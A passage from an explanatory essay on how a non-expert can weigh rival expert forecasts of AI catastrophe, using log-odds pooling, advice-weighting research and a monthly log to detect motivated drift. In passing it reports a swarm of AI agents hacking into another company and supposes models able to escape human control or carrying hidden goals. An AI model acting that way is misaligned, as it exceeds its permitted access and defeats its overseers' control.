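By this standard, too, the reader should move a long way toward the outside figures. She has never scored her own forecasts or studied the field, and she has no specific reason to think she would do better than the tournament's participants. The critic also advises people to spend most of their time on the subject itself and less on who is reliable. That is good advice for her, because knowing more could eventually justify keeping a different number.

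### When the experts disagree

These rules are easier to follow when experts agree. Hanania says that a non-expert can generally trust a consensus, but that the field can't agree on anything about AI extinction.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that a layperson choosing between rival experts look at how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree with it, its members' credentials, what interests or biases they might have, and how often they have been right. The reader can apply all five criteria to the tournament's two groups.

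- **Arguments.** In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics and worried participants could each summarise the other side's case, and neither side crumbled.
- **Agreement.** The AI models on AIRO agree with the experts, but they may have learned from the experts' figures. Goldman warns that extra voices add nothing if they would have repeated the opinion whether or not it was true.
- **Credentials.** Each group has its own kind, and nobody awards credentials for forecasting catastrophes.
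- **Bias.** Many of the experts had links to effective altruism. The superforecasters had practised on short-run questions, where it usually pays to expect little change, and they may have carried that habit over.
- **Record.** The two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions.

None of Goldman's five tests is decisive. Later philosophers have doubted whether tests like these can do as much as he hoped, because a novice needs some expertise to apply them well. The clearest example is judging whether someone has really answered an objection.

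Lewis says that where experts disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer. He also considers cases where it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing bombs was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. An outsider could have asked whether people from one group were persuaded after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both had decided.

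The first of these tests gives mixed results for AI. Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on what AI will be able to do, and have overtaken them on some questions, but during the tournament neither group persuaded the other about catastrophe. The larger LEAP panel is the nearest thing to a third party, and its 5% estimate lies between the two groups' figures.

Elga has a different way out, which the reader should be wary of using. He notes that people rarely regard their political opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about all these related questions, so even before considering abortion itself, she would expect Beth to be wrong about it too. The equal weight rule therefore doesn't require Ann to meet Beth halfway.

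The superforecasters expect slower change than the reader does, but that is a weaker reason than Ann's for not treating them as equals. Ann has worked through the neighbouring questions, whereas the reader took her views on the pace of change from the same podcasts as her 20%. If she excluded everyone who disagreed with those views, she would be left only with outside figures that already agreed with her. She has better reason to count both groups equally and then decide what to do about the gap.

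### How far people usually move

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people use advice. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and may revise the first answer. The usual measure of how much the advice counted is

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, 1 means that she adopted it, and 0.5 means that she split the difference. The average weight is typically around 0.2 to 0.3, although participants would usually have done better by splitting the difference. The usual explanation for the low average is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. The weights also vary a lot, since many people ignore the advice completely on one question and accept it on the next.

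These experiments use factual questions, and the adviser is often another participant, so the numbers may not carry over to specialists' forecasts of catastrophe. But the experiments do suggest that an adjustment made by feel will probably be too small. If the reader started at 20% and gave an outside figure of 5.2% a weight of 0.25 in log-odds, she would move to about 15%. Half weight would take her to 10.5%, though the move to 15% might already feel like a large concession to her.

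### Pooling the two groups

To use one outside figure, she first has to combine 2.13% and 12%. The simple average is 7.1%. The alternative is to average the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

$$o=\sqrt{0.0218\times 0.1364}\approx 0.0545,\qquad p=\frac{0.0545}{1.0545}\approx 5.2\%$$

The simple average is right if she thinks one of the groups has the correct probability and she has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both medians are imperfect measurements of the same number, with errors that multiply or divide the odds.

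Conveniently, the geometric mean also gives her the same answer whether she pools first or updates first. Suppose both groups learn something that doubles their odds. Their estimates rise to 4.2% and 21.4%, and the geometric mean of their odds also doubles, from 0.0545 to 0.109. With the simple average, doubling the odds of 7.1% gives 13.2%, but averaging the two updated estimates gives 12.8%. These results match only if she also gives the experts slightly more weight, because they thought such evidence more likely.

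There is a decent argument for each rule. The institute's study traced much of the disagreement to worldviews, and if one worldview is correct, 7.1% is the better summary. The reader uses 5.2% because she already keeps her records in log-odds and it is close to the LEAP experts' 5%. The choice of rule matters less than the choice of group, as the table shows. In each row, she gives her own 20% and the outside figure equal weight in log-odds.

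| Outside figure | Probability | Her estimate after moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters alone | 2.13% | 6.9% |
| AI experts alone | 12% | 15.6% |
| Both, geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Both, simple average | 7.1% | 12.1% |

Someone who picked the group she liked better could end up at 6.9% or 15.6% and feel either way that she had deferred to the evidence. Switching pooling rules changes the result by less than two points.

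### Letting the disagreement set the weight

So far she has given the outside figure half the weight only because half is a natural default. She could instead set the weight by how uncertain each number is. Suppose there is a right answer, meaning the log-odds that an ideally informed forecaster would give, and that her estimate and the outside figure both miss it by random, independent amounts. Let $s_0$ be the typical size of her error and $s_1$ the typical size of the outside figure's error, both in log-odds. If she puts weight $w$ on the outside figure, the expected squared error of the combination is

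$$(1-w)^2s_0^2+w^2s_1^2$$

This is smallest when

$$w=\frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2+s_1^2}$$

The less sure she is of her own number, the further she moves, and the more the outside sources disagree, the less she moves.

For $s_1$ she can use the spread between the two groups. Their log-odds, −3.83 and −1.99, are 1.84 apart. The standard deviation of two numbers is the distance between them divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which here is about 1.3. For $s_0$ she tries 1, which means she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the right answer lies between 8% and 40%. The outside figures then get a weight of 1/(1 + 1.69), or about 0.37. This lowers her log-odds from −1.39 to −1.95 and her estimate from 20% to about 12%.

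The calculation is less exact than it looks, mostly because of $s_1$. Computing $s_1$ this way treats the two groups as two independent draws from a population of possible expert groups, and two draws give almost no information about a population's spread. Even if the groups were random and independent, a standard 95% interval for the true spread would run from about 0.6 to over 40, and the weight could be anything from 0.75 to nearly zero. The groups also weren't random, because the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited two different kinds of people.

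The two groups were not independent either. Participants in both read the same background material and the same list of earlier estimates, so they may share an error that doesn't show up in the distance between them. If they shared none, their pooled figure would be more accurate than either group's alone, and the right $s_1$ would be 1.3 divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or 0.92. The weight would rise to 0.54 and the reader would end up just below 10%. By using 1.3 for the pooled figure, she in effect assumes a shared error of about 0.92, and nobody knows whether that is too large or too small.

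Treating each group as a single draw also ignores the disagreement within it. In one analysis of the tournament's raw data, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 among 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The medians are more stable than the individual estimates, but calling 2.13% the opinion of superforecasters overstates their agreement.

Another problem is that the more the experts disagree, the closer the formula keeps her to a number she got from podcasts. That would be reasonable only if her own uncertainty stayed the same, but it should rise. If people who spent dozens of hours on a question end up 1.84 apart in log-odds, the question is hard, and her own error is probably larger than she thought. The next table keeps $s_1$ at 1.3 and changes only $s_0$.

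| $s_0$ | Her two-in-three range for the right answer | Weight on the outside figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% to 29% | 0.13 | 17% |
| 1 | 8% to 40% | 0.37 | 12% |
| 1.3 | 6% to 48% | 0.50 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 3% to 65% | 0.70 | 8% |

An $s_0$ of 0.5 would be a bold claim for someone who has read a few articles. Even a value of 2, which may sound absurdly vague, is too small for the Samotsvety forecaster who wavered between 0.2% and 20%. Lewis's sundial is the extreme case, where $s_0$ is so large that she adopts the 5.2%. A result between 8% and 12% is easy to defend, but where it falls in that range depends on $s_0$, which she has to guess.

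She should also keep the 20%. Lewis recommends holding two numbers, a credence "by my lights" and a credence "all things considered", because people who defer to each other's adjusted numbers count the same opinion more than once. In his example, Adam gives a claim 80% and Beatrice gives it 40%. Beatrice moves to 60%, halfway to Adam, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie's own view is 40%. He gets 53% if he averages the three original opinions, but 60% if he uses Beatrice's adjusted figure, which already includes Adam's opinion.

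The reader can make the same mistake on her own. Suppose she writes down 12%, forgets that it already includes the outside figures, and next month applies the same weight to the same figures. She would move to about 9% with no new evidence. To avoid this, she records 20% as her own view and 12% as the number she acts on, and starts every new calculation from 20%. If a friend asks for her opinion to average it with others, 20% is the more useful answer.

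The formula also assumes that her errors are independent of the experts', but her 20% came partly from experts on podcasts. This is another reason not to treat its result as precise.

### Comparing part by part

A single weight for the whole estimate assumes that she is equally unreliable about every part of it. Lewis discusses a compromise in which people judge for themselves which considerations bear on a question and how they connect, but defer to others on the strength of each one. In his example of early space travel, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether a rocket could produce it. Someone who treated the whole question as astronomy would have deferred to astronomers on this deciding point.

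The reader split her estimate into an 80% chance that AI displaces humans as the main force in the world and a 25% risk of catastrophe if it does. No published forecast is split this way, so to compare parts she has to divide her estimate as LEAP did, by how fast AI progresses up to 2030. Earlier she gave rapid progress 60%, slow progress 10% and something in between 30%. She now estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 27%, 5% and 11% respectively, which combine to 20%.

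The table lists these beside the panel's medians, again using the panel's unconditional 5% for the middle case. The last column gives the log-odds midpoint between her risk and the panel's.

| Progress by 2030 | Her chance of it | Her risk | Panel's risk | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 60% | 27% | 10% | 16.9% |
| In between | 30% | 11% | about 5% | 7.5% |
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3.2% |
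| Overall, with her chances | | 20% | 7.7% | 12.7% |

She can now see how much each concession would lower her estimate. If she accepts that she has been too sure of rapid progress and changes the three chances to 40%, 40% and 20%, but keeps her own risks, her estimate falls only to about 16%. If she keeps her chances and moves halfway to the panel on the risks, it falls to 12.7%. Doing both lowers it to about 10%.

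She can follow whoever builds a good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress, even if that means giving up her own opinion entirely. She can't yet do that with LEAP, because the panel hasn't published a probability for rapid progress.

Differences over what counts as caused by AI could explain part, but not all, of the reader's large disagreement with the panel about the risk given rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause if progress is rapid, and the median expert gave 15%. The reader gives 27% to AI alone. Even if the panel attributed every catastrophe this century to AI, she would still be well above it, so she must expect something to go wrong that the typical panelist doesn't.

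## Using the outside figures to catch motivated drift

The reader's own estimate is 20%, and after giving the outside figures some weight she acts on 12%. To catch drift, she has to track the 20% against the outside figures, because the 12% is already partly based on them.

### Setting up the log

She starts by choosing her outside figures, before there is any news to react to. Her main one is the LEAP experts' 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The panel answers nearly the same question as she does and, unlike the 2022 tournament, is still running.

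LEAP has published its catastrophe figure only once, so the reader also wants a source that updates more often. The Forecasting Research Institute says AIRO updates in close to real time. If she merges the two sources, she has to fix their weights now. Giving three-quarters of the weight to LEAP's 5% and one-quarter to AIRO's 12.3%, averaged in log-odds, produces 6.3%. Reversing the weights produces 9.9%. Swapping the weights midyear could therefore raise her outside figure by more than half even if neither source changed. To keep things simple, she gives LEAP all the weight and records GPT-6 Astra's AIRO forecast in a separate column.

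On the first day of each month she writes down the two parts of her estimate, the 80% chance that AI displaces humans as the main force in the world and the 25% chance of catastrophe if it does, with a line or two of reasons for each. Only then does she look up the outside figures. She copies out the exact question and the dates on which the forecasters answered it, because publication can come much later. Then she calculates the gap

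$$G_t=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is her own estimate at date $t$ and $q_t$ is the outside figure. For 20% and 5% the gap is 1.56, which means that her odds are 4.75 times the panel's. If she and the panel give the same weight to the same news, the gap stays at 1.56 however far the two numbers move.

She also needs to know how much her estimate varies when she has no new evidence. She estimates from scratch on four days spread over two weeks, without looking at her earlier answers, and gets 15%, 20%, 20% and 27%. In log-odds these have a standard deviation of about 0.30. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.43. Four estimates give only a rough measure of this variation, but she can still conclude that a move from 20% to 16%, which is 0.27 in log-odds, isn't worth investigating.

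### A fall from 20% to 8%

Suppose that by June 2027 her estimate has fallen to 8%. Suppose also that LEAP asked the same experts its catastrophe question again that spring, and their median was still 5%.

| | October 2026 | June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces humans by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 25% | 10% |
| Her own view | 20% | 8% |
| Her log-odds | −1.39 | −2.44 |
| LEAP experts | 5% | 5% |
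| LEAP experts' log-odds | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Gap | 1.56 | 0.50 |

Her odds have fallen from 0.25 to 0.087, a factor of about 2.9, while the panel's haven't changed. The gap between them in log-odds has therefore fallen by 1.06, about two and a half times her usual variation.

The whole fall in her estimate comes from the 25%. She still thinks AI will probably displace humans, but she has become much more relaxed about what happens to people afterwards. Few facts constrain that second judgment, so on Kunda's account drift would most likely show up there. She also signed a thirty-year mortgage in the same eight months, which may have given her a motive to be more optimistic.

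She should ask what she learned between October and June. A factor of 2.9 calls for a lot of evidence. It would be justified if, say, researchers had found a reliable way to detect hidden goals in AI systems, and she thought this discovery had a 60% chance of appearing by mid-2027 in a world that avoids catastrophe and a 21% chance in a world heading for one. But such a discovery would probably have changed the panel's estimate too. Her notes list two podcast episodes and an essay arguing that AI systems would find people useful to have around. She can ask whether she would have accepted an equally good essay that argued the opposite. If not, she is applying the double standard that Dawson and colleagues found with their card puzzle. She can also reread her reasons from October and mark the ones she has since found a flaw in. If she can't mark any, and has merely stopped thinking about them,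 the mortgage becomes the better explanation for her new estimate.

None of this would prove that she is biased, because the same entries could have innocent causes. The most likely one is that she learned something the panel already knew. Most of what an outsider reads about AI is not new to the panel, so it wouldn't change the panel's figure. If she first came across the argument in 2027 that governments would react to smaller disasters before a large one happened, she could reasonably lower her estimate, even though LEAP's forecasters had already allowed for that argument in 2026.

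She may also have lowered her own view because the panel's was lower, in which case the change belongs in the 12% she acts on. Or the 20% may have been too high to begin with. She took it from articles and podcasts by worried people, so the fall could be the correction of an earlier upward drift. The log treats its first entry as the baseline, but it doesn't show whether she was thinking clearly when she made it.

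If the panel had moved as well, she would need to explain only the difference. Suppose her estimate rises from 20% to 33%, which doubles her odds, while the panel's rises from 5% to 7.3%, which multiplies its odds by 1.5. The ratio of her odds to the panel's has then grown by a third. This widens the log-odds gap by 0.29, which is within her usual wobble.

### Why checking the level would have missed it

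The reader's earlier estimate of 20% was above all four group figures she had collected, which ranged from 2% to 12%. Her current estimate of 8% is in the middle of them. If she had compared only the level of her estimate with theirs, she would have concluded that her thinking had improved.

It is easy to find a published number that agrees with a personal estimate. In 2023 the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Shendruk's table of public figures starts with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at "above 0%" and ends with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, at above 95%. Even the group medians range from below 1%, for the tournament superforecasters on extinction, to 25%, among the leaders at the existential-security summit.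 Much of this spread comes from different outcomes, deadlines and conditions, but someone looking for support doesn't usually check those. She could support an estimate of 20% by citing the worried half of the 2023 collaboration, whose median was 20%, though for a much narrower outcome, or an estimate of 8% by citing the product of two Metaculus forecasts.

Matching the questions carefully removes some of the spread, but experts can disagree widely on the same question, even when its outcome is easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a LEAP question about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

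The change in the gap, by contrast, is the same whichever group she uses.

| Outside figure, unchanged | Her odds as a multiple of theirs at 20% | At 8% | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.13% | 11.5 | 4.0 | −1.06 |
| LEAP experts, 5% | 4.75 | 1.65 | −1.06 |
| Tournament's AI experts, 12% | 1.83 | 0.64 | −1.06 |

To see why, suppose that a well-informed, unbiased forecaster would have log-odds of $\theta_t$ at date $t$, and that a group's log-odds are always $\theta_t+b$, where $b$ is the group's constant lean. Write $\ell_t$ for the reader's log-odds. Between two dates the gap changes by

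$$G_2-G_1=(\ell_2-\ell_1)-(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

and $b$ has dropped out.

This also answers part of Shendruk's objection that combining many hunches only produces "a single baseless number". The check can work even if the panel's 5% is wrong, as long as the forecasters respond to evidence. If they would keep saying 5% whatever happened, the log would flag every sensible change the reader made. LEAP's forecasters have revised their answers about AI's impact by 2040, which is a good sign, but that question is easier to think about than the death of a tenth of humanity.

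The lean also has to stay constant, and some evidence would change it. If METR found that leading models could escape human control, the 2023 sceptics would raise their estimate about tenfold, but the invented worried participant's odds would rise by a factor of only 1.4. The two sides would then disagree about how much the world had changed as well as about how dangerous it was, and the reader's apparent drift would depend on which side she compared herself with. A milder version of this may already be happening. Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI more than experts have, partly to correct an old underestimate. If their catastrophe figure rises for this reason, a reader who never made that mistake has no reason to raise hers.

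### When the sources seem to move

Two well-known figures appear to show experts changing their minds in opposite directions. The AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, an increase of 0.75 in log-odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, a decrease of 0.95. The reader could use that decrease to justify nearly all of her fall from 20% to 8%, and a friend whose estimate had doubled could just as easily use the AI Impacts increase to justify the change.

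The institute's two figures come from different people, at most 32 tournament experts in 2022 and the much broader LEAP panel in 2026, and the wording wasn't identical either. A change in who answers can account for a drop of this size by itself. Suppose worried experts give 22% on average and the others give 2%. A group that is half worried has an average of 12%. If only 15% of the group are worried, the average is 5%, and nobody has changed their mind. (The institute publishes medians, which behave less neatly, but the effect is the same.)

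AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same, so its rise is harder to dismiss, but it drew a new sample and the mean rose much less. An earlier pair of rounds shows why it is risky to rely on any one number. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, fourteen months apart, AI Impacts greatly enlarged its sample. The mean probability that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" in the long run fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Anyone tracking only the first question would have recorded a clear fall in researchers' fear.

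Publication dates can mislead her too. AI Impacts collected the 10% figure in December 2024 but published it in September 2026, the month of the warnings from Anthropic's staff. If she logged figures by publication date, researchers' worry would seem to double just as the headlines appeared. Portfolio told its Hungarian readers that surveys had been measuring this fear for years.

Estimates with a near deadline shrink as the deadline approaches. The LEAP experts' 0.3% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 covered about four and a half years. If the risk were spread evenly, a forecaster whose opinion hadn't changed would give about half that figure in autumn 2028. For deadlines as distant as 2100, the effect over a few years is tiny.

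AI forecasts can shift when a new model replaces an old one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared 241 models and found that expensive ones tended to give higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the top. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones after an adjustment for price and other differences. Replacing a cheap model with an expensive one can therefore raise a dashboard's forecast. Asking a chatbot once a month is also unreliable, because only 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between the models and their settings. The rest came from differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised the share to 85%.

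Her rule is to count a change only when the same people, or the same model, answered the same question at both dates. LEAP did this for AI's impact by 2040 in its eighth wave, but has not yet done it for catastrophe. Until it does, she leaves the new entry in the LEAP column blank, because copying over the previous month's 5% would make missing data look like a steady opinion.

### How the check can go wrong

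The most common way to spoil the check is to choose the source after seeing the result. Suppose someone follows five sources, and each is equally likely, independently of the others, to drift slightly up or down in a given month for no good reason. The chance that at least one moves in the direction she wants is 31 in 32. Hopeful people can do this, and so can frightened ones. A frightened person could pick either of two personal estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), both far above any group median. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. She could also pick *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose experts gave 18 of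 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, but its threshold for "catastrophic" was far lower than hers.

The reader can still add a good new source to her list, but she can't use it to explain a past change in her estimate unless it has comparable figures from before and after the change.

If she simply copied the outside figure, the gap would always be zero and she could learn nothing more from the log. She would also lose the reasons behind her own number, which are the only part of it she can examine. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters may well be better judges than she is, and she already allows for that in the 12% she acts on. But if she stops forming her own view, she won't notice when a friend's worry or a new mortgage starts to change it.

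A subtler problem is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to end up close to whatever number a person saw first. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. The two medians differ by a factor of about 2.5 in odds, nearly as large as the reader's unexplained fall.

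LEAP's 5% is much more informative than a number from a wheel of fortune, and it ought to influence what she does. But if she sees it just before making her own estimate, it will pull the estimate down, and the gap will shrink for no reason she could name. So she writes her number first. Last month's entry is an anchor too. If she looks at her 20%, she may write 19%, then 18%, and never notice that she is moving toward 8%. So she covers the old entries until she has written the new one, then compares it with both the first entry and the previous one.

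Several sources can also repeat a single opinion. The 241 AI models gave similar answers, 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the study's author doubts that they are independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about the risk when no such consensus exists among humans. A rise in the researchers' published median could later turn up in chatbots' answers and in the articles people write with their help. The reader might then see three sources move because of one survey.

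The hardest failure to detect is a drift that everyone around her shares. Suppose she starts going to events on AI risk and her estimate climbs from 20% to 50%. The audience at the Harvard event gave a median in the 40% to 60% range before anyone had spoken, although their question was broader. Compared with a crowd like that, she would seem to have moved from well below the typical view to agreeing with it. But her log-odds gap from LEAP's 5% would have grown from 1.56 to 2.94. A fall in her estimate would be similarly hard to notice among AI enthusiasts who all find the subject silly.

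If a frightening month raises the forecasters' estimates as much as hers, the gap stays the same and she won't see the drift in her log. She can then read the forecasters' reasons, which LEAP collects in writing and the Forecasting Research Institute summarises. In Wave 9, for example, people who expected governments to restrict an AI release soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, and to powers under the European Union's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. She can check facts like these for herself. If the only reason given for a rise in the risk figures is a general sense that things are getting worse, she should be as suspicious of it as she would be of a rise in her own estimate.

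### After alarming news

Suppose the reader's estimate was 20% on 1 September 2026 and, after several days of headlines, she writes down 40% on 12 September. Her odds have risen from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of about 2.7. In odds, the rise is almost as large as the later fall to 8%, though it would probably feel different. She is more likely to be challenged about the rise, because it takes her away from respectable published figures, while the fall brings her closer to them.

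The outside figures can't help her much for those two weeks. LEAP's experts had already answered in May and June. AIRO's first published forecasts date from 10 September, when the warnings were already in the news, so she has no earlier ones to compare them with. Manifold's traders will have reacted to the same headlines as she did. She has to go through the news itself and judge how much evidence it contained.

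The four people who had impressed her were Coxon, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers reported. Hinton defended the 10% figure on the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

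These four aren't separate pieces of evidence. Hubinger was echoing Coxon, who had been his colleague until that week, and Hinton was endorsing a number already in circulation. If the group together is worth only one piece of evidence that multiplies her odds by 1.28, she should move from 20% to about 24%. Counting each of the four separately would take her to 40%.

Even that may be generous, because she learns something from a worried researcher's opinion only if she didn't expect it. She already knew that people at Anthropic worry about extinction. Suppose she thinks there was a 90% chance that someone there would have said so publicly by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Then Hubinger's post multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and takes her to 22%. Christiano's statement might deserve more weight, because the word "now" suggests that he had changed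 his mind, and she could look up why.

Events are stronger evidence than opinions here. The Los Angeles Times article about Hubinger's estimate mentions that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company in July. This is closer to the demonstrations of dangerous behaviour that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had said would change their views, and it could reasonably raise her estimate by more than all four statements. But if she raised her estimate when she first read about the hack, she shouldn't raise it again because a September article reminded her.

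She should also reverse the test she later uses on the comforting essay. If a respected researcher had resigned from a university that week and posted that the risk was below 1%, would she have cut her odds by a factor of 2.7? If she would have ignored the post, the headlines have probably frightened her more than informed her. In the experiment by Garrett and colleagues, people who were anxious about an unrelated speech took in more bad news than calm people did.

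So she logs the 40% as provisional and makes no large decisions based on it. Two weeks later she estimates again without looking at the entry. If she still gets about 40% and can write down what justifies the extra factor of 2.7, she keeps it, even though it leaves her further from the panel than before. If she gets 23%, she keeps both entries, so that the next time the news is bad she can see how far her estimate jumped in September and how quickly it came back down.
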